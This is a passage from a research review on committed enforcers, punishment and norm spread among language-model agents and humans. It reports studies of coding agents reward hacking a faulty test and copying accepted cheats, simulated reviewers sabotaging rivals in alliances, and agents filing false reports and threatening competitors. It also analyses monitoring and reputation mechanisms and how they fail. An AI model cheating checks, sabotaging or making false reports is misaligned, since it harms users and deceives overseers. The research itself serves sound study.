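Committed agents can also often leave before the change is complete. When three names were available and a direct change was feasible, withdrawing these agents early shortened their work in 66–84% of cases, but the third name took over instead in 3–13%.

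### Why a name is easier to change than a habit of defecting

At these payoffs, an agent earns more by switching to the new name once more than half of its partners use it. After all the agents have switched, each earns the same as before.

A minority can succeed because agents see few interactions. Suppose each agent plays whatever most of its last five partners played, and 20% of a very large population is committed to the new name. At first, about 6% of the others will have met at least three committed agents in their last five interactions. They switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. By this calculation, the whole population switches once about 17% of agents are committed, or 11% if agents remember only three interactions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold and Llama-3-70B's threshold for the stronger name are close to these figures. The other results need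 further explanation, such as a model's preference for a particular name.

An agent that follows this rule copies the majority, which is also the best response to the partners it remembers. The naming game therefore cannot show whether language model agents would still copy the majority when copying would lower their payoff.

In a prisoner's dilemma without fines, an agent earns more by defecting however many others cooperate, so following committed cooperators lowers its payoff. An agent that copies an enforcer also pays the fee for punishing. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) draws a related distinction between conventions, which coordination alone can sustain, and norms, which sanctions reinforce. This distinction explains why committed agents can leave once they have changed the name a group uses,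 whereas enforcers who rely on deterrence have to stay.

Ashery and colleagues noticed that even in the naming game, agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score.

### Committed partners in a dilemma

Huynh and colleagues come closer to testing whether agents copy others when doing so lowers their own payoff. They placed one model in the group-risk game described earlier, with five scripted partners who contributed either nothing or the maximum in every round. The table shows the model's average total contribution out of 40 units.

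| Model | Beside copies of itself | Partners give nothing | Partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Three of the five models gave less with the most generous partners than with partners who gave nothing. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its contributions much toward those of its partners. Huynh and colleagues found similar free riding when the generous partners were other language models. In their study, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok 4.20 agents.

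This response is more attractive here than in an ordinary public goods game, where the model's contribution would still help the others. In this game, five partners giving the maximum reach the group's target by themselves in six rounds, so anything the model adds is wasted. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a language model agent will contribute simply because everyone around it does.

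Committed defectors have a more visible effect. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) instructed five of 104 agents to keep defecting through five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. This lowered cooperation from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. These rates include the five defectors. Among the other 99 agents, cooperation fell by 8 or 9 percentage points, to about 87% and 69%.

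If everyone met the five defectors equally often, defecting only against them would have lowered the other agents' cooperation by less than 5 points. Some defection therefore probably spread to pairs without a committed defector. Agents may have copied the defectors, or an agent that had just been exploited may have expected its next partner to defect too.

Five enforcers would have a much harder job in the same population. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points instead of 3, and only about one partner in 21 would be an enforcer. For deterrence alone to make cooperation the better choice, each enforcer would have to fine a defector more than 41 points.

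The users who deploy agents can also copy one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for group dilemmas, under instructions to favour either the group or themselves. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over. In their public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.50 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. They assumed the imitation rule, so the result applies to users who follow payoffs and is little evidence of whether the models themselves imitate.

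### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on copying, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer. Agents could often open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected.

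In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained. The table gives the percentage of agents that then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting figure for GPT-5.6 Luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

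Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This resistance may not extend to other settings or versions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on small open models could induce cheating in stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that in those experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

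Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer accepted 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In a separate experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised.

That line is the closest these experiments come to a public fine, and two thirds of the agents ignored it. But it was a weak fine, because the agents read only that somebody else had been penalised, not how severely, and were never penalised themselves. We can't infer from this result how they would respond to losing something of their own.

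It is also unclear how much the agents were following a teammate and how much they were picking up a technique. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. But changing the label while keeping the code the same changed behaviour a good deal. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission while the code shows agents how to pass, and both could be true. An enforcer's example has neither advantage if every agent already knows how to cooperate and nobody rewards cooperation.

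### When the good example looks like failure

Vaid also tested something close to a committed honest minority. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The honest agents made up 25% of the population, the share that was enough to change a convention among people.

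The honest agents did not stop cheating from spreading when they stayed silent. Cheating among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Honest behaviour may even have encouraged some of the cheating, by showing other agents that following the rule led to failure. About 21 agents (11%) cheated in the first of those rounds, although only six had the planted cheater as a neighbour. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

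Committed enforcers have the same difficulty when defectors are common, because an enforcer usually ends a meeting worse off than the defector it fines. Adding enforcers may not help much until their fines make defection look like the worse strategy.

Honest agents reduced cheating more when they warned others than when they only set an example. When the 64 honest agents also posted messages about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warning had to come before the record showed the cheat as accepted. Once the record did, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning also had to be in the team chat, since a note in the record beside an honest agent's code had no effect.

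This is a reason for an enforcer to state the rule to everyone and to punish a defection before it has visibly paid off. A fine several rounds later may deter the defector but come after the other agents have learned from the defector's success.

Replacing agents may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect depended on staying in the same conversation, so an operator can remove much of it by starting a new one.

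### Committed agents that both cooperate and punish

No published experiment appears to have placed a committed minority that both cooperates and punishes among language model agents that are free to choose. Vaid's honest agents never changed their policy, and some objected to cheating, but they imposed no penalty. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' cooperator-punishers gave up some of their own payoff to punish, but they could change strategy by imitating others. In one of those simulations, agents kept switching between two punishing strategies that earned the same, which agents with a fixed policy could not do.

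The missing experiment could compare two fines chosen from the payoff table. The enforcers would first impose a fine smaller than the gain from defecting, such as 0.3 at a dilemma strength of 0.5. If cooperation still rose above the level in a group without enforcers, deterrence could not be the reason, at least for agents that understood the payoffs. Raising the fine to 0.8, with enough enforcers to make defection unprofitable, would show how much deterrence adds. The enforcers should not send messages in either version, because Vaid's warnings changed behaviour without any fine.

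## What happens when agents turn enforcement against cooperators?

In the payoff table, punishing cooperators only hurts the punisher, but it can benefit the punisher when agents compete. If agents share a limited number of customers or votes, removing one leaves more for the rest, so agents can use a system that punishes on request against their competitors.

### Why hurting a cooperator can pay

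Suppose 16 agents share 64 votes a round, or 4 each. If one of them gets a rival removed, the remaining 15 have 4.27 each. If the removal uses up the equivalent of 1 vote, the agent that arranged it recovers the loss within four rounds. But the 14 agents that did nothing gain the same number of extra votes per round, so antisocial punishers have second-order free riders here, as in the model of Szolnoki and Perc.

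According to *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), evolution can favour both prosocial and antisocial punishment if the benefits go mainly to the punisher or its kin, rather than equally to everyone in the group. The paper adds that it is hard to see how antisocial punishment could bring such an advantage. Among competing AI agents, there are at least two ways around this problem. Punishing may not reduce the punisher's own payoff, in which case even a small share of the gain leaves it better off, or the punishers may form an alliance.

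*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an alliance can increase a reviewer's incentive to mark down a rival's paper. In its simulated conference, every reviewer is also an author, and marking down a rival's paper may free a place for one of the rejected papers. If 100 papers are equally likely to get that place and the reviewer wrote two of them, the reviewer's expected gain is 0.02 acceptances. If the reviewer belongs to an alliance of five, each with two papers among the 100, and counts its allies' papers as its own, the expected gain rises to 0.10 with the same risk of getting caught.

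Li and colleagues also ran the conference with 50 language model agents, ten of them in two alliances of five. An audit caught a dishonest score 1% of the time and led to a two-round suspension. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents outside the alliances marked down rivals in 12% or 20% of the cases where they could, depending on the submission rules, while those inside did so in 75% or 80%. Qwen3.7-Flash agents did so in 11–13% of cases outside the alliances and 30–32% inside.

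The shared goal explains only part of this. When Li and colleagues told alliance members to count only their own papers, DeepSeek agents still marked down rivals 39% of the time and Qwen agents 26%. The researchers attribute the rest to language models' known tendency to favour their own group.

Higher stakes also increased sabotage. Among simulated reviewers that only maximised their acceptances, sabotage rose from 10% to 61% of opportunities when an author's past scores determined how many papers it could submit later.

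### False reports among competing agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave competing language model agents the power to report one another for breaking rules. They used three environments:

- In social media marketing, each agent advertises a product. Sixty-four simulated users each vote for at most one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In a chatbot contest, two agents answer the same request. The one that more of five simulated users prefer gets a reward of 1.
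- In a fishery, agents harvest from a shared lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. The stock regrows, but it can collapse.

The rules came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and an agent removed after a report earned nothing from then on. Filing a report did not reduce the reporter's own earnings, so a bad agent that breaks the rules and reports compliant rivals is an antisocial punisher that loses nothing by punishing.

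Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They fine-tuned the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They made other agents bad with a prompt that told them to win at any cost, hinted that they could get rivals removed, or directly told them to use reports to remove rivals.

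The first mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. In marketing and the chatbot contest, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones.

Ye and Steinhardt think the bad agents were acting strategically. In marketing, competitors are interchangeable, so removing an honest rival is worth as much as removing a dishonest one with the same number of votes. In the fishery, the benefit depends on how much the removed agent takes. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, but a single agent may take up to 100. Removing an agent that takes 100 saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes 11.

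This explanation fits marketing better than the chatbot contest. About half of the chatbots win each round however many there are, so removing a rival raises an agent's expected reward only if that rival is unusually strong. The chatbot prompt also told agents in one sentence to consider both their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule, which may have led them to connect the two. Accurate reporting was easier in the fishery, where everyone could see everyone else's harvest.

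The agents' written reasoning supports the interpretation that false reporting was strategic, at least in marketing. One bad agent reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and bad agents reasoned this way far more often than good ones. A few also threatened rivals or asked other agents to report them. Bad agents filed more false reports after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples than on 10,000. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the first.

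The agents do not seem to have weighed the size of the gain closely, though. In marketing, removing one of 64 agents gives each remaining agent about 0.016 more votes a round, a seventeenth of the gain with 16 agents, yet false reports were about equally common at both sizes. When an agent gives up nothing to file a report, any gain is enough to make a false one worthwhile.

Prompted agents were less selective about whom they reported. Those told only to win filed a few more false reports than good agents in marketing and the chatbot contest, but in the fishery they reported so freely that most agents were gone within three rounds.

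### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every reported agent.
- Checked has a small language model compare the reported agent's recent actions with the rules. It removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire works like Checked, but it removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each reporter a reputation and adds it to a suspicion score for the reported agent. The model checks that agent only when the score reaches a threshold.
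- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

If the model has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f̄ of them, the agent's reputation under RepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f̄).

Everyone starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone. Under EscRepVote, the first false report counts three times, the second six times and the third nine times:

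(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f̄)).

Suppose an agent repeatedly files two true reports and then a false one. The table shows its reputation after each false report listed. The middle column uses a rule that counts every false report three times, which Ye and Steinhardt analysed but did not test.

| True and false reports so far | RepVote | Every false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
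| **2 and 1** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **4 and 2** | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| **6 and 3** | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| **20 and 10** | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Under RepVote, this agent can trigger checks by itself indefinitely, even though a third of its reports are false. The triple penalty pushes its reputation below the threshold, where it levels off at 0.40. Under EscRepVote, its reputation keeps falling, and after 30 reports it would have to report the same agent six times to trigger one check.

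Under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 true reports to stay at the threshold after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. It can make 9 false reports out of 300 without falling below the threshold, compared with 100 under RepVote.

The same formula penalizes honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. If one in every twenty of an agent's reports is rejected, its score rises to 0.84 after the first twenty reports, then declines, and is below the threshold by the sixth mistake, at 120 reports. This hardly matters in a game of 15 rounds. But a committed enforcer reports every violation it sees, so in a long-running system it would fall below the threshold sooner than other agents. To prevent this, an operator would need to let old mistakes expire.

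### How well the mechanisms worked

After each round, Ye and Steinhardt recorded the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that a mechanism had removed. Their score compares these shares over the whole simulation. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marketing, fine-tuned** | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
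| **Marketing, told to win** | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| **Marketing, abuse hinted** | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| **Marketing, abuse ordered** | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbots, fine-tuned** | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| **Chatbots, told to win** | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| **Chatbots, abuse hinted** | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| **Chatbots, abuse ordered** | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
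| **Fishery, fine-tuned** | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| **Fishery, told to win** | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| **Fishery, abuse hinted** | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| **Fishery, abuse ordered** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one. It needed fewer checks than Checked did in eight of the twelve settings. Backfire came first in five of the six settings where the prompt hinted at or ordered abuse, but it scored only 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots, which is the lowest score in the table and worse than removing agents at random.

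Both results come from the way Backfire treats reporters. It removes agents whose reports are rejected, which gets rid of bad agents quickly when they flood the system with false reports. But it also removes good agents when they make honest mistakes or when the checking model wrongly rejects their reports. EscRepVote never removes an agent for what it reports, so a mistaken reporter only loses influence. An operator who expects open abuse might therefore choose Backfire, and one who doesn't know what to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

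The small differences in the table mean little because each score is an average of eight runs. In a follow-up with four runs per setting, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against fine-tuned marketers and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against chatbots told to win.

There are larger reasons for caution. Real agents do not divide neatly into good and bad, and half of a real population is unlikely to be bad. The environments are simplified simulations with a fixed set of agents, so agents could not return under new names with fresh reputations. The scores also rely on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to decide who really broke the rules. No agent in these simulations attacked the checking model.

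The score also measures only which agents a mechanism removed. It does not show whether the remaining agents broke fewer rules because they feared removal, so the results are more about exclusion than deterrence.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

A committed enforcer can misjudge its rivals, even though it does not lie about them. Suppose each enforcer fines a cooperator by mistake with probability e1 and misses a defector with probability e2. Suppose also that the enforcers are the only prosocial punishers, antisocial punishers are a share A of the population, and every punisher imposes the same fine β.

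A defector can then expect to lose f(1 − e2)β in fines, and a cooperator (f × e1 + A)β. Cooperation is the better choice if the difference is greater than r, the gain from defecting, which means

**f(1 − e1 − e2) − A > r/β.**

This condition is newly derived from the payoff table, and none of the cited studies states it. It has a close precedent in the economics of crime. When a learner meets only enforcers (f = 1 and A = 0), the condition matches the one that Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) give for a risk-neutral thief in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. They credit a 1986 paper by Png with the underlying result that the two kinds of error weaken deterrence equally.

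Suppose 40% of the population are enforcers, with r = 0.1, β = 0.3 and no antisocial punishers. The left side of the condition must exceed 0.33. With perfect enforcers it is 0.40, so cooperating earns 0.02 more than defecting. If the enforcers instead fine 10% of cooperators and miss 20% of defectors, the left side falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and defecting earns 0.016 more.

The operator could restore cooperation by raising the enforcer share above 48% or the fine above 0.36. Catching every defector would also be enough, since it would raise the left side to 0.36, but ending the mistaken fines would raise it only to 0.32, which is too low. If e1 and e2 add up to 1 or more, no fine or number of enforcers can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting.

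Error rates this high are realistic. Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on individual agents with those of a stronger model. Taking the stronger model as correct, GPT-5-mini missed 20–24% of rule-breakers and wrongly flagged 3% of compliant agents in marketing, 6% in the fishery and 18% in the chatbot contest. At these error rates, a population would need 38–61% more enforcers than if they made no errors. The simulations used a far smaller model than GPT-5-mini to do the checking.

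Some offences are much harder to detect than others. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that shared a resource, and language model detectors caught some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

Missed defectors and mistaken fines weaken deterrence equally, but once every learner cooperates, there are no defectors left to miss, while mistaken fines continue. In the example, each cooperator would go on losing 0.012 per meeting, which is tolerable. Removal would be a much worse penalty. A 2% chance of wrongful removal in each round would eliminate 26% of compliant agents within 15 rounds.

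### Experiments with mistaken punishment

People respond to both kinds of mistake. Rizzolli and Stanca let students steal 10 euros from another participant, with a 10-euro fine for theft. Without errors, 29% stole. When 25% of thieves escaped and 25% of honest players paid the fine, 77% stole. Because the fine equals the gain, even a small error rate makes theft profitable, so the condition predicts a large increase.

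Mistaken fines weakened deterrence somewhat more than missed thefts did. In a second experiment with 144 students, 75% stole when half of the thieves escaped, and 92% stole when half of the honest players paid the fine. This is probably because losing one's only 10 euros hurts more than gaining an extra 10 euros pleases. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the players' starting money to even out this effect, the difference disappeared.

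Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested automatic fines in a public goods game with 390 students. Keeping a point instead of contributing it gained a player 0.7, and the fine was either 0.6 or 0.8 for each point kept. Without errors, the larger fine raised contributions to 17.3 out of 20. That fine could deter a selfish player only if the error rate was below 12.5%, but both error rates they tested, 25% and 50%, were higher.

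These errors reduced contributions by 23–42%, and the reduction was about the same whether free riders went unfined or contributors were fined. Average earnings then fell below those in the first round without fines in nearly every experimental condition. An enforcer that errs this often can therefore be worse than none. But contributions also fell when the fine was 0.6, which was too small to deter a selfish player even without errors. People were evidently not just comparing payoffs, so the condition is better at locating the point where incentives change than at predicting how much people contribute.

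Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that when information about contributions was unreliable, giving only one party the power to punish stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. *The cost of noise* (2022) reports that randomly applied punishment also failed to sustain cooperation in a repeated public goods game.

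*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) found a more hopeful result in a theoretical model, where punishment made up for some kinds of faulty information, such as overlooked free riders, at little cost. But when the faulty information itself reduced cooperation, there was more to punish, and the fees and fines could leave everyone worse off.

### What a fixed policy gains and loses

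A committed enforcer ignores its own payoff, so competition gives it no reason to report honest rivals. Its policy also stays fixed, so an agent with a rule to report problems would keep doing so even if training never rewarded it. *Avalon-M1* shows that a learned habit of enforcement can disappear. At every stage of training, at least 99% of agents required to sign a doctored safety report refused. But the share of simulations in which an agent reported problems to human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero near the end. The researchers suspect that training never rewarded reporting, though they did not test this.

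The disadvantage is that learners can study a policy that never changes. Suppose half of a population are enforcers that never fine a cooperator but miss 20% of defections, with r and β as before. If the misses are random, every way of defecting carries the same risk, the left side of the condition is 0.40, and cooperation pays. If the enforcers always miss the same fifth of behaviours, a learner that finds one of them is never fined for it. Because e2 is 1 for that behaviour, no fine will deter it. Other learners may then copy the behaviour, as agents copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments.

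An operator should therefore worry less about the average miss rate than about the behaviour that enforcers are most likely to miss. It helps if enforcers vary what they check somewhat unpredictably, because learners then cannot rely on the same behaviour going unchecked. This may also make deterrence last longer. Markussen and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Dai, Hogarth and Villeval in which cooperation lasted longer after audits ended if the audits had been rare and irregular, since people took longer to notice that they had stopped. The operator can also improve the enforcers' detection from time to time while keeping their commitment to punish fixed.

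Enforcers that act on other agents' reports have a second weakness, which is that a liar can get them to fine cooperators. In the example where 40% of agents are enforcers and they miss no defectors, false reports that led them to fine one cooperator in six would be enough to cancel deterrence. The liars would pay no fee, and enforcers that punished more reliably would be more useful to them.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports a similar effect in a setting without punishment, where false safety warnings steered agents away from a service provider. Requiring independent confirmation helped but delayed action on genuine warnings from a single source. Weighting sources by reputation is also vulnerable, because an agent can behave honestly until it has influence and then misuse it, as *MiniRep* (2026) points out. EscRepVote limits how often an agent can do this, but an agent that had filed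 36 accurate reports could still file three false ones without losing its power to trigger a check.

The outcome also depends on who chooses which enforcer judges whom. In simulations by Li and colleagues with 10,000 reviewers, members of an alliance of 20 gave one another's papers top scores whenever they could. With random assignment, 0.24% of the alliance's papers were accepted this way. That rose to 71% when reviewers could request particular papers and the conference granted 30% of allies' requests. Random assignment protects a large population because allies seldom review each other's papers, but a larger population adds no such protection once allies can choose each other.

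## What have trials with people and in multi-agent systems shown?

People cooperate more when they meet bots that always cooperate, but the increase is much smaller when they know their partners are bots. Among AI agents, the dedicated enforcers tested so far often repair bad behaviour instead of punishing it, so a good result does not always mean deterrence worked.

### People who meet bots that always cooperate

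Shen and He, who led the simulations of punishing bots, have also tested fixed cooperators on people. In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024), students played fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new anonymous partner. Two cooperators earned 2 units each, and two defectors earned nothing. A defector who met a cooperator earned 4, and the cooperator lost 2. Defecting therefore always earned 2 more than cooperating. This corresponds to a dilemma strength of 1, the highest value in the simulations.

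The bots cooperated in every round and never punished. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in treatments where each student met either only other students or only bots. A questionnaire after the game sorted the students by how much they valued other people's payoffs.

| Partners | All students | Prosocial students | Individualistic students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other students** | 14.3 | 19.1 | 8.4 |
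| **Bots, with nothing disclosed** | 31.3 | 44.7 | 17.1 |
| **Bots, described only as players who always cooperate** | 32.8 | 48.1 | 17.0 |
| **Bots, described as bots that gain nothing** | 17.3 | 28.0 | 11.9 |

Deterrence cannot explain the increase, because the bots did not change what a student gained by defecting. The students were responding to the example, or returning a favour. Even so, they defected in about two thirds of their choices when they knew that the partner would cooperate.

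Telling students that their partners were bots removed most of the effect. The 120 students in that treatment were a separate group, and they scored lower on the questionnaire than the others. The researchers think knowing about the bots made them less prosocial, but the group may have been less prosocial to begin with. The difference between treatments also appears among prosocial students alone, so the group's make-up probably does not explain all of it.

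Another 480 students met bots in only some of their rounds. The percentages below are converted from the reported regression coefficients, assuming the regression was logistic.

| Chance of meeting a bot | Cooperation, not told | Cooperation, told that some players always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 14% | 14% |
| **25%** | 11% | 17% |
| **35%** | 13% | 19% |
| **50%** | 18% | 22% |
| **75%** | 20% | 26% |
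| **100%** | 33% | 34% |

A small share of undisclosed bots seems to have lowered cooperation slightly, but the group with no bots was made up of different students, so the three-point gap may only reflect who took part. It is safer to conclude that undisclosed cooperative bots did not raise cooperation until students met them about half the time, whereas announced ones raised it when students met them a quarter of the time.

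Results from other experiments are mixed. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that a few covert cooperative bots can raise cooperation if they are spread widely through a network, but that several well-spread covert bots made no difference in another experiment. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* tested 128 participants and found no significant difference in wealth or satisfaction between groups that could see which players were bots and groups that could not.

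### Bots that stop cooperating with defectors

A bot can penalise defection by refusing to cooperate in the next round, without giving up some of its own payoff to impose a fine. The simplest policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the partner did last. A tit-for-tat bot follows a fixed policy, but it is not a committed enforcer because it sometimes defects.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, compared such bots with others in two experiments with 4,171 people. Each person played ten rounds with a programmed partner, described as either a bot or a human, and then ten with a new partner, a real person. In the first experiment, people's odds of cooperating were 2.5 times as high with tit-for-tat, and 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated, as with a partner that acted at random.

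When people thought their partner was a bot, their odds of cooperating were about a third as high as with a supposed human. Over the ten rounds, they also took more advantage of bots that always cooperated than of supposed humans who did the same.

The effects carried over to the next partner. People whose first partner had played tit-for-tat had 3.1 times the odds of cooperating with a new human, compared with 1.9 times for those whose first partner had always cooperated. Those whose first partner had been labelled a bot had about half the odds of those who thought they had played a human. Enforcement by bots could therefore leave people more cooperative after the bots have gone, but labelling the bots reduces this effect. In the first experiment, both members of each new pair had faced the same kind of partner, so each met someone with similar habits, which may have enlarged the carry-over.

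Bots that reciprocate generosity face the same difficulty in networks. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), 2,192 people played in groups of two humans and two bots. Each player could give up to 10 tokens to a neighbour after learning what that neighbour had given to someone else. The bots gave as much as their neighbour had given. People who knew about the bots gave about half a token less. The reduction was concentrated among those giving to a bot, so people seem to have withheld help from the bots rather than from one another.

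### Whether people accept a bot as a punisher

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a helper either kept some money or shared it equally with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher watched and could give up a quarter of its money to make a selfish helper lose half. Afterwards, an onlooker decided how much money to entrust to the helper or the punisher. Bots could play any role except the onlooker.

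Punishing a selfish helper raised trust in human punishers by 21 percentage points and trust in bots by 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people seem to have approved of bots that punished selfishness about as much as they approved of people who did. This trust might also ease the second-order problem for human punishers, because onlookers may entrust them with enough money to make up for the fee.

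People were much less likely to punish selfishness when the victim was a bot. Punishers fined 48% of the people who refused to share with a human but only 27% of those who refused to share with a bot, and fining the latter earned the punisher only 5 points of trust. People also shared less often with bots (59% of the time) than with humans (86%). In a mixed population, people may therefore leave most defection against AI agents unpunished, and an operator could not count on them to supplement its enforcers in those cases.

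The trial does not show whether bot punishers deter anyone. Suppose a helper has $100. The helper keeps $50 after sharing and $100 after refusing, or $50 if fined for refusing. A fine only removes the gain from refusing, so at a 48% chance of punishment a selfish helper still expects to keep $76 by refusing. Most people shared anyway, probably in part because sharing raised the trust they received by 54 points.

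Alam and Rai's punishing program, described earlier, comes closer to testing deterrence by a designated punisher, but the participants took it for a person.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots tried to change who interacted with whom. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, and this strategy worked better than adding tit-for-tat bots. Even a single bot could increase cooperation. *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes a successful bot of this type that openly suggested people connect with cooperators and drop defectors. Such a bot fines nobody, so defectors lose only if people follow its advice, and each person can still leave it to others to exclude defectors.

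### What people's reactions can tell us about AI learners

The same calculation determines whether punishment makes defection unprofitable for people and for machines, but most of the human results above had causes other than payoffs. Students doubled their cooperation with bots that did not change the gain from defecting, and people gave less when they learned the recipient was a program.

A reinforcement learner has neither reaction unless its training gives it one. If its input does not identify bots, it cannot treat them differently, and if its reward does not include other players' payoffs, it has no reason to return a favour. It may also need thousands of rounds to learn what a person can work out from the instructions. A language model agent can read that its partner is a bot, but only a test on that model can show whether this changes its behaviour. The same treatment may even have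 opposite effects on people and AI agents. Students cooperated more with partners who always cooperated, whereas three of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested gave less to a group of fully generous partners than to a group that gave nothing.

Human trials are a better guide to populations that will include people, such as online communities and marketplaces. How people respond to an enforcer in these settings can depend on its identity, its reputation and what it appears to gain from punishing.

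### Dedicated enforcers among AI agents

The remaining cases differ in how the enforcer acts and in whether anyone can learn from what it does.

| Setting | Type of evidence | What the enforcer does | Do the others adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone patrol** | Simulation | Corrects a faulty drone | No |
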